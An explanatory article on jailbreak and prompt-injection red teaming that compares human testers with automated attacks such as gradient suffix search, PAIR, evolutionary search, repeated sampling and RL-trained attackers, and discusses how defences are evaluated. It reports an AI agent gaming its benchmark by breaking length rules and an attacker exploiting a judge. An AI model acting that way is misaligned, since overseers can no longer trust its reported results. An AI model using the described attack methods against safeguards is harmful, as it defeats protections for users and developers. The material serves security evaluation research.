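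Li and colleagues, who all list Scale AI as an affiliation, explicitly decline to call human red teaming superior. But their result shows that the standard automated attacks of 2024 missed many failures that trained people found in about 15 minutes. It doesn't show how people would compare with an automated search adapted to each defence, which Nasr and colleagues studied later.

### Cost, skill and stamina

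Li and colleagues say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. They suspect that this is why most researchers who propose a defence test it only with algorithms.

Skill is also very uneven. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge, while the most active user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of all attempts. This matters because a worst-case test depends on its best attacker. Suppose one tester in 300 can break a certain system. A team of six has about a 2% chance of including such a person, and a crowd of 339 has about a 68% chance. Li and colleagues had at least six testers for each defence, which was enough to find common weaknesses but could easily have missed one that requires rare talent. Even in Anthropic's much larger demo, a single team found the one clear universal jailbreak.

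A good jailbreaker may lack knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues also took a Llama 3 model, applied a method meant to remove its hazardous knowledge of biology, and had their testers try to recover that knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them spend a total of 240 hours on 43 questions. The testers still beat the six algorithms combined by 25.6 percentage points, but they succeeded less often than on HarmBench, and an attacker trained in biology might have done better.

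Human tests are hard to repeat because the testers change. If a second round finds fewer jailbreaks, the model may be safer, or the best testers may have been unavailable. Bringing back the same people doesn't solve this, since they have learned from the first round. Evaluators can save successful attacks and replay them, and Li and colleagues published 537 of their testers' conversations for others to use, but saved attacks become less useful over time, as any fixed benchmark does.

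Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them engaged.

Human testers also get tired, though neither Li and colleagues nor Mulla and colleagues measured fatigue directly. One of Li and colleagues' testers compared breaking CYGNET to squeezing lemons until your hands cramp. On Crucible, one user's script got a chatbot to reveal a protected database entry on the 614th attempt. Mulla and colleagues think someone working by hand would probably have given up after a few dozen.

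## How automated attack search works

In automated attack search, an algorithm rather than a person decides what to send the model. Nasr and colleagues describe most of these attacks as a loop with four steps. The algorithm proposes some inputs, scores the model's response to each, selects the most promising inputs, and updates whatever it uses to propose the next ones. The loop ends when an input succeeds or the budget runs out.

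The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from and how the algorithm makes its next proposal:

| Method | Access to the target model | Score | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights | Probability of a chosen reply | The current input with one token swapped |
| Rewriting | Outputs | A judge's verdict | A second model's revision of the last prompt |
| Evolutionary and tree search | Outputs | A grade, often from a third model | Variations on the best inputs so far |
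| Random sampling | Outputs | A judge's verdict, used only to decide when to stop | A new random variation of the original request |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs, in large numbers | A reward for each success | A prompt from a model trained to attack |

### Gradient search

The best-known gradient method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and changes nothing else. To compare suffixes, it needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. That number is the loss:

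L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix and y is a reply the evaluator chooses in advance. A language model writes one token at a time, so p(y | x, s) is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given everything before it. The algorithm searches for the suffix with the smallest loss. A loss of zero means the model is certain to begin with the chosen reply, and a loss of 10 means the chance is about one in 22,000.

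The chosen reply in Zou and colleagues' work is an opening phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. They expected that a model that started by agreeing would go on to give the harmful answer. They did not use the harmful answer itself as the chosen reply because an answer can take many forms and each one fits only a single request.

An invented example shows why the algorithm has to test the swaps that the gradient suggests. Suppose a toy language has four tokens, which a toy model reads as the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 6. The suffix consists of two tokens, u and v, and the loss is

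L(u, v) = (u − 3)² + (v − 1)²

The search starts at u = 0 and v = 0, where the loss is 10. The gradient there is (−6, −2), which predicts that the loss will fall by 6 for each unit added to u and by 2 for each unit added to v. There are six possible swaps:

| Swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 4 | 5 |
| u = 3 | −8 | 1 |
| u = 6 | −26 | 10 |
| v = 1 | 8 | 9 |
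| v = 3 | 4 | 13 |
| v = 6 | −2 | 34 |

The swap with the best prediction, u = 6, brings no improvement, and three of the predicted losses are negative, which a real loss can't be. The predictions are poor because a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a big one. The gradient was still right that u should go up. The algorithm therefore uses it to make a shortlist, such as the top two swaps for each token, and runs the model on all four. It picks u = 3, which raises the probability of the chosen reply from one in 22,000 to 37%.

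Setting v = 1 would now bring the loss to zero, but the gradient still ranks that swap last for v, so the next shortlist leaves it out. A search that accepted only improvements could stop at this point and miss the zero-loss attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes the best swap it has tested even if the loss goes up. Here it would move to v = 3, with a loss of 4, and from there to v = 1.

In a real model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps. Zou and colleagues tested 512 of them at each step, drawn at random from the shortlist, and ran the search for 500 steps. That makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations for one attack.

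Small differences between algorithms can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, tests as many swaps per step as Greedy Coordinate Gradient but tries them all at one position, which it picks beforehand. Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 produce exact harmful sentences. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the sentences and Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 57%.

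Gradient search suits developers, who have their own models' weights, and anyone testing an open model. It can find inputs that cause failures and that no person would think to type. But Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences they tested, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

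### Rewriting by an attacker model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaced the gradient with a second language model. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer complies with the harmful request. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the judge's verdict, then writes a new prompt along with a short assessment of the previous one. The attacker model's weights don't change, so it learns only from the text of that conversation.

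PAIR sent the target at most 90 queries per request. It jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 evaluations per request. PAIR also worked on GPT-4, a closed model, for 48% of requests, but it succeeded on only 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2.

PAIR's prompts are harder to filter out than gibberish because they are written in ordinary language. Chao and colleagues tested a filter that blocks improbable text, without adapting either attack to evade it. The gradient attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. Developers can also often see why a PAIR prompt worked by reading it.

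PAIR usually fails by repeating itself. It found most of its jailbreaks on the first or second try, and in very long conversations the attacker model got stuck in a loop. The attacker model's instructions came in three versions, each with its own style of persuasion, and it found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna with one version alone. Safety training may also make the attacker model less effective. GPT-3.5 did worse in this role than Mixtral, a smaller open model, and Chao and colleagues suspect this was partly because Mixtral had less safety training. PAIR is a good first test of a closed model and takes few resources to run, but if it fails, a different kind of attack may still succeed.

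### Evolutionary and tree search

Each PAIR conversation follows a single line of revisions. TAP, a related method, instead uses a tree search, which generates several revisions of a promising prompt, continues from the best and drops the others. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that this lets TAP explore more widely.

Evolutionary search works with a pool of prompts. It makes new ones by altering a prompt (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover), then keeps those that score best. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes an early attack of this kind as a black-box version of Zou and colleagues' method, because it also searched for text that works on many requests but needed only the model's outputs.

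Nasr and colleagues' version used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mutate attacks. At each step, the model read some earlier attempts with their scores and wrote eight new ones. The program grouped attempts by length and by how much they differed from the rest, then kept the best in each group so that one successful trick couldn't displace all the others.

The score matters more than the choice of evolutionary algorithm. If it records only success or failure, all failed attempts look the same and the search becomes random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model comment on each attempt and grade it from 1 to 10. However, a misleading grade will steer the whole pool in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues also find that automated searches often produce less varied attacks than people do.

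Evolutionary search is especially useful for adaptive attacks, because the tester can describe the defence to the mutating model. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an AI agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the mutating model had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it had the full details.

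### Repeated random sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses no learning. The method makes small random changes to the spelling and letter case of a harmful request, sends the result and starts again from the original request. It stops when a judge flags a harmful answer or after N attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when each was sent once, unchanged, and to 78% when the method had up to 10,000 attempts at each. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% under the same attack. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand.

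The random changes give a partly random model many different chances to fail. If request i has a probability pᵢ of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

ASR(N) = the mean, over requests i, of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N

Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding on half of the requests and a one in 10,000 chance on the other half. After 100 attempts at each request, the attack has succeeded on about 50% of them, nearly all from the easy half. Further gains take far more attempts because almost all the remaining requests are hard. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the attack has succeeded on about 82%.

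This regularity lets researchers forecast the success rate of many attempts from a smaller number. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the N attempts must be genuinely different. If a model always picks its most likely next word, sending it the same text 10,000 times amounts to one attempt.

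Random sampling often finds prompts that don't work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The method also stays close to the wording of the original request, so it will rarely find an attack that needs a new idea. It is a good baseline because a more elaborate search should beat it with the same number of queries.

### Training an attacker

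PAIR starts from scratch with every request. To reuse what worked in earlier attacks, a tester can train the attacker model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) has a model write thousands of prompts at once and tests them, then trains the model to prefer prompts like those that scored well. Even before this training, its attack success rate on HarmBench, with GPT-4 as the judge, was 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, compared with 39% and 3% for PAIR.

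Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of attacking and training many times. *PISmith* (2026) applies it to prompt injection with access only to the target's outputs. The reward r is 1 if the target carries out the hidden instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and training looks for

φ* = the attacker weights φ that maximize the mean of r over tasks and over the prompts that the attacker writes

For each task, the attacker model writes a group of K prompts. Training makes the prompts that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every prompt in the group fails, or every one succeeds, there is nothing to compare and the weights don't change. When each prompt has probability s of success, the chance that a group teaches the attacker anything is

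1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

A group of ten prompts has a 99.8% chance of containing both successes and failures if half of all prompts succeed, and about a 1% chance if one in a thousand does. Against a strong model, the success rate can be practically zero, and then training never starts.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Two leading reinforcement-learning methods, one of them PISmith, scored exactly 0% against both. Yin and colleagues then trained the same small attacker, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on easier target models first, so that it always had some successes to learn from. The attacker then succeeded on 93.8% of the test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra within ten attempts. The earlier 0% results were therefore failures of the training method. The improved method is also fragile,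 since its success rate on Luna was 1.4% when training started with a different target.

Another remedy is a more informative reward. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses a separate model to compare each new attempt with the best one so far and estimate which is more promising, even if both failed. The attacker can then improve before its first success, provided the comparisons are reasonably accurate.

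Trained attackers tend to repeat whatever worked, a problem called "diversity collapse". *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds two rewards for variety to counter it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training reliably made attacks more effective but not more varied. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse on average than those from the best trained models. An extra reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others collapse.

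Training an attacker is worthwhile when a tester will use it many times, for example on each new version of a model. OpenAI has an internal attacker of this kind, GPT-Red, but has not released it or the details of its training.

### From an open model to a closed one

Gradient search can attack a closed model only by transfer, which means optimizing a suffix on open models and then trying it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They think the GPT models may have been more vulnerable than Claude 2 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

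Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside four small open models. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", v. Earlier work had found that adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses refusals. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix s moves a request x away from refusal:

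push = a(x) · v − a(x, s) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations after the request alone and a(x, s) for those after the request with the suffix. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes for each model. Suffixes with a larger push worked on more requests, and requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly were easier to break. Whether two requests had similar topics made little difference to whether a suffix for one worked on the other. This helps explain how gibberish optimized for one request can break an unrelated one, because it weakens refusal in general. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* likewise found that a suffix optimized on a single request and a single model can work on others.

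If two models have learned to refuse in similar ways, the same text may weaken refusal in both. This extension of the result is plausible, but small open models are weak evidence about large closed ones. Transfer is also uneven. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) transferred gradient attacks to Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model, with only 15% success. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations fail to.

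A longer search on the open models can make the suffix transfer less well to closed models. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the open models never went back up. The search had probably begun to fit the suffix to quirks of the open models. A tester who sends only the final suffix may miss an earlier one that would have worked.

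Readable prompts often transfer better to other models. Chao and colleagues tested jailbreaks that had worked on Vicuna against GPT-4, where 27% of PAIR's readable prompts succeeded, compared with 4% of the gradient attack's. They attribute the difference to the meaning of PAIR's prompts, which exploits weaknesses shared by models with similar training data. A trained attacker can also write new prompts for a model that wasn't used in its training. The one that Yin and colleagues trained on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 47.3% of test cases against the newer GPT-6 Luna within ten attempts.

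### Why the score is not the harm

If a gradient search targeted only a bare "yes", it could find a suffix that changes the subject, so that the model agrees to something harmless. To prevent this, Zou and colleagues chose a target opening that repeats the request, but the model can still agree and then write nonsense. The search can also make the opposite error, which is harder to notice. It may discard a suffix that would produce a harmful answer, because the answer opens differently and the suffix scores poorly.

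Checking the whole answer helps only if the check is accurate. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty listed phrases, most of them typical of refusals, so even gibberish could count as a success. A detailed harmful answer would count as a failed attack if it contained the word "illegal", which is on the list.

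A judge model can follow the meaning, but it makes mistakes too. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. They chose Meta's Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless cases but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. With that judge, PAIR would keep searching after nearly half of its real successes, so its reported success rates are probably too low.

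Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing what the search optimizes. A simple stand-in, such as an opening phrase, narrows the search and speeds it up, while a judge's score for the full answer is closer to the real goal but reflects the judge's biases. The algorithm may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. One of Nasr and colleagues' trained attackers got high scores just by repeating a string. Because of this risk, the team checked all its successful attacks by hand.

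## The case for making automated search the standard

Supporters of automated attack search think nobody should call a model or safeguard robust until it has withstood a strong search aimed at it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Real attackers adapt to the defence they face.
2. A test that is weaker than the attacker makes the defence look safer than it is.
3. Automated search gets stronger with more computation, and other people can repeat it.

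If these hold, a claim of robustness should have to survive a strong adaptive search. The evidence for adaptive testing is very good, but the evidence that an algorithm can do it without people is weaker.

### Whether real attackers adapt

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how the system works, a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Nasr and colleagues apply this rule to language models and also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of chips can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way good encryption is.

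In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had defeated two deployed safeguards, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The queries cost about $330 and $210 respectively, but the attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

Most people who misuse a model probably can't do anything like this. The institute notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use outside tools, points out that an attack success rate only measures how susceptible a model is once an attack reaches it. The real danger also depends on how common such attacks are, who has the access to carry them out and what they cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore want defenders to make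 attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness.

A weaker form of the premise still holds, because only a few attackers need to adapt. An expert may need months to find an attack, but others can then use it by simply copying and pasting, as with the DeepSeek jailbreak that spread on social media. The objection is stronger when a developer can ban accounts and fix the flaw before many people have copied the attack.

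### How far weak tests mislead

Nasr and colleagues measured how much a weak test can overstate a defence's safety. They tested twelve defences, which either add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from among gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a human competition with more than 500 participants. They tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted. AgentDojo includes a static attack, a template that is the same for every defence. The evolutionary search could instead make up to 800 queries to find a working attack in each of 80 test cases.

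The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each attack succeeded against agents running on two models. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
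| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Someone who used it to test Spotlighting on that model would have measured a 0% success rate and might have wrongly credited the defence. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without Spotlighting and 47% with it, so the defence did seem to help on GPT-5 Mini, but it made almost no difference on Gemini.

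The gap was even wider on MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, but the search reached 96%. When Nasr and colleagues added Spotlighting to the model, the static attack succeeded in 1% of cases and the search in 99%.

The PIGuard filter resisted best on Gemini, where the search still succeeded 71% of the time. But with the filter, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without one. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last if the filter were adjusted to block fewer harmless inputs.

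The remaining defences did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. It also beat StruQ, another training defence, in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a secret key to detect injections, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that two other researchers had also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, after making only three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

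Nasr and colleagues did not test a random sample of defences. They left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen test cases. These systems can handle only a limited set of tasks, so they are not a general solution. But the twelve defences that failed try to recognise or resist malicious text, so their failures are weak evidence about designs that prevent such text from determining the agent's actions.

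A strong search can also make a model look worse than it is if the judge counts harmless answers as successes. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that automated judges can overestimate attack success by up to 213%. This is less of a worry for the AgentDojo results, because the benchmark checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

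### People against search

Participants in the human competition, which had $20,000 in prizes, collectively found a successful attack in every challenge. The evolutionary search attempted 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence, and succeeded in 69% of them.

This is good evidence against relying on automated search alone. If the evaluators had run only the search, they would have reported no successful attack in nine of the 29 scenarios, but people broke all nine.

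This comparison is much weaker evidence that people are better attackers. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and often hundreds of people tried. The automated search had only one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. If each run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, three independent runs would succeed at least once 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but it could still close much of the gap with human attackers.

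Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The success rate per submission is even less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3% with no defence. The filter can hardly have made attacks easier. One likely reason for the difference is that the competition rewarded short attacks, which gave people who had already succeeded a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

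Nine months later, OpenAI reported the opposite result with a far stronger internal attacker, GPT-Red, which it had trained with about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the attacker with human testers in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

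The two studies count human success differently. Nasr and colleagues gave the whole crowd credit for its best attack, while the technical paper, also called *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), compares average success rates, so weak human attacks lower the score. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write an attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them.

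GPT-Red's lead still shows that a trained attacker can far outperform the average human attack in scenarios someone has already set up. Wallace and colleagues say this doesn't make GPT-Red universally better, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries.

### Whether search scales and repeats

More computation clearly helps. Wallace and colleagues compared two attackers given the same number of queries. The one that saw the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts, especially when there were many queries. But extra computation only helps if the attacker can use it. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones, but it stopped making progress on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

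AI agents can also improve the search algorithm itself. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 published gradient-based and related attacks, their results, and a script that tested new algorithms with a fixed amount of computation. The agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a new algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times per run.

The best algorithms the agents developed succeeded in all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, though the agents had developed them on unrelated models. The best earlier method succeeded in 82%, even after automatic tuning. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe, two separate runs produced algorithms that succeeded on 80% and 75% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method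 succeeded on 48%.

The MetaSecAlign test only required the model to output one harmless word, so the 100% result is weak evidence of how much damage an attacker could do. The algorithms also need access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators normally can't run them on a closed model, though its developer can.

The agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods, and did much worse without the library. In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements started to game the test, for example by making the attack longer than the rules allowed. Its score on the development task improved, but its success on new requests did not. *Claudini* nevertheless argues that agent-run search should be the "minimum bar" for evaluating a defence. This is reasonable for developers who have the weights, because a defence that fails against recombined old methods is unlikely to stop someone with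 a new idea.

More computing power does not guarantee new attack strategies. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they expect running several searches in parallel to help more than running a single search for longer. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, while training against many different defenders produced more varied attacks.

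Other researchers can rerun a search if its code, models and settings are public. OpenAI sensibly withholds GPT-Red to keep it away from malicious users, but outsiders then have to trust OpenAI's results.

No attack has yet become a standard for language models as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. Limbach and colleagues want one that needs only a model's outputs, works on any defence without redesign and takes little enough computation for routine use. They say existing adaptive attacks take too much labour or computation, and that Nasr and colleagues' methods need unrealistic amounts of computation. That criticism seems overstated for the evolutionary search. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, although each proposal also required a call to a large attacker model.

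### What a defence should have to survive

A developer who tests a model with the strongest available search will also want to train the model against that search, which weakens the test just as training on published jailbreaks weakens a fixed benchmark. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target. They regard surviving automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and still recommend human testers who know exactly how the defence works.

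GPT-5.6 is an example of the problem, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to write attacks for the model's training and to measure its progress. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes as the user and tries to override the developer's instructions.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on material they had kept out of its training, including the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and whole types of task. The model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test. These tests were harder by design, and grading errors made a perfect score impossible on some of them. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though the researchers had switched off the safeguards outside the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the saved human attacks from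 that competition.

The improvement is real, but the 0.05% alone makes the model look much safer than the other tests suggest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends testing with attacks kept out of training, to show whether the defence generalises, and with a new adaptive attack, to show whether the defence has merely moved the weakness elsewhere. A developer that uses the same search for training and testing needs both tests, and should use a different attacker for the adaptive attack.

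### Robustness results expire

Better search can overturn a robustness result even if the model never changes. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Any earlier test of GPT-5.1 without that class of attack had missed a serious weakness, however careful the testers were. Nasr and colleagues reported a 96% success rate against the MetaSecAlign defence in October 2025, three months after it was published.

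Recent models are vulnerable too. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna had a 0% success rate until Yin and colleagues found a better way to train the attacker. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.05% figure, which is for GPT-Red's own attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bad results can also become outdated. The attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore have to keep testing to learn both whether a repair worked and whether a defence still holds.

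A robustness claim should therefore include the date of the search as well as its method and budget. Evaluators should repeat the test when a clearly better search appears, even if the developer has not updated the model. If AI agents keep making search algorithms easier to improve, evaluators will have to retest more often.

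## What counts as a successful attack

A robustness claim also depends on how the evaluator counts successes. The same attack on the same model can have a success rate of 8% or 80%, depending on how many attempts each request gets and how the evaluator combines the results. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can raise the rate further.

### One test, four success rates

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 jailbreak prompts on each of ten forbidden requests and gets one answer to each prompt. Of the 200 answers, 16 are harmful. The evaluator could report any of these figures as the ASR:

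| What the evaluator counts | Result | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get a harmful answer | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| Requests that get a harmful answer on the first attempt | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Requests that get at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Requests on which the best single prompt works | 3 of 10 | 30% |

An attacker who keeps trying cares about the 80% of requests on which at least one of the 20 prompts worked, while someone who wants one prompt to share cares about the 30% on which the best prompt worked. If a universal jailbreak must work on at least 75% of requests, none of the prompts qualifies on its own. The 30% is probably too high, because the evaluator picked the best prompt after seeing the results. Testing that prompt on new requests would give a fairer figure.

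It is often unclear which figure a published paper reports. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that definitions of attack success rate (ASR) were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation. They also think the name is misleading, since an ASR is usually the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

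### What extra attempts do to the figure

If every attempt on every request has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts at a request succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a model instead always complies with 1% of requests and never with the rest, the average success rate per attempt is also 1%, but 100 attempts at each request still succeed on only 1% of requests. Trying each request once can't distinguish these two models.

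Two studies can also report the same 50% attack success rate for very different models. In one, the model complies with half of the requests on the first attempt and never complies with the others. In the other, each attempt has a 0.7% chance of success on any request, and the attacker makes 100 attempts per request. Banning accounts after ten attempts would leave the first model's rate at 50% but cut the second's to about 7%.

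Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient for 250 steps on each of 100 HarmBench requests, then compared the success rate with one answer per request to the rate with 50. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one answer that the judge classified as harmful.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
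|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 4 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2 | 11 |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 after one answer and less safe after 50. The two specially protected models seem about equally safe after one answer, but differ after 50. Anyone choosing between these models needs to know how many answers an attacker could request.

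Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model picks its words. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But Generation Exploitation had 392 answers to choose from for each request (eight from each of 49 settings), while Greedy Coordinate Gradient had one. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

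When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of answers, a single answer succeeded about 20% of the time at almost every setting. More random settings did better only over many attempts. They lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, which is enough for someone who asks 49 times.

A new jailbreak should therefore have to succeed more often than the plain request does when repeated the same number of times. On Llama 2 7B, 83% of plain requests succeeded within 50 attempts. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

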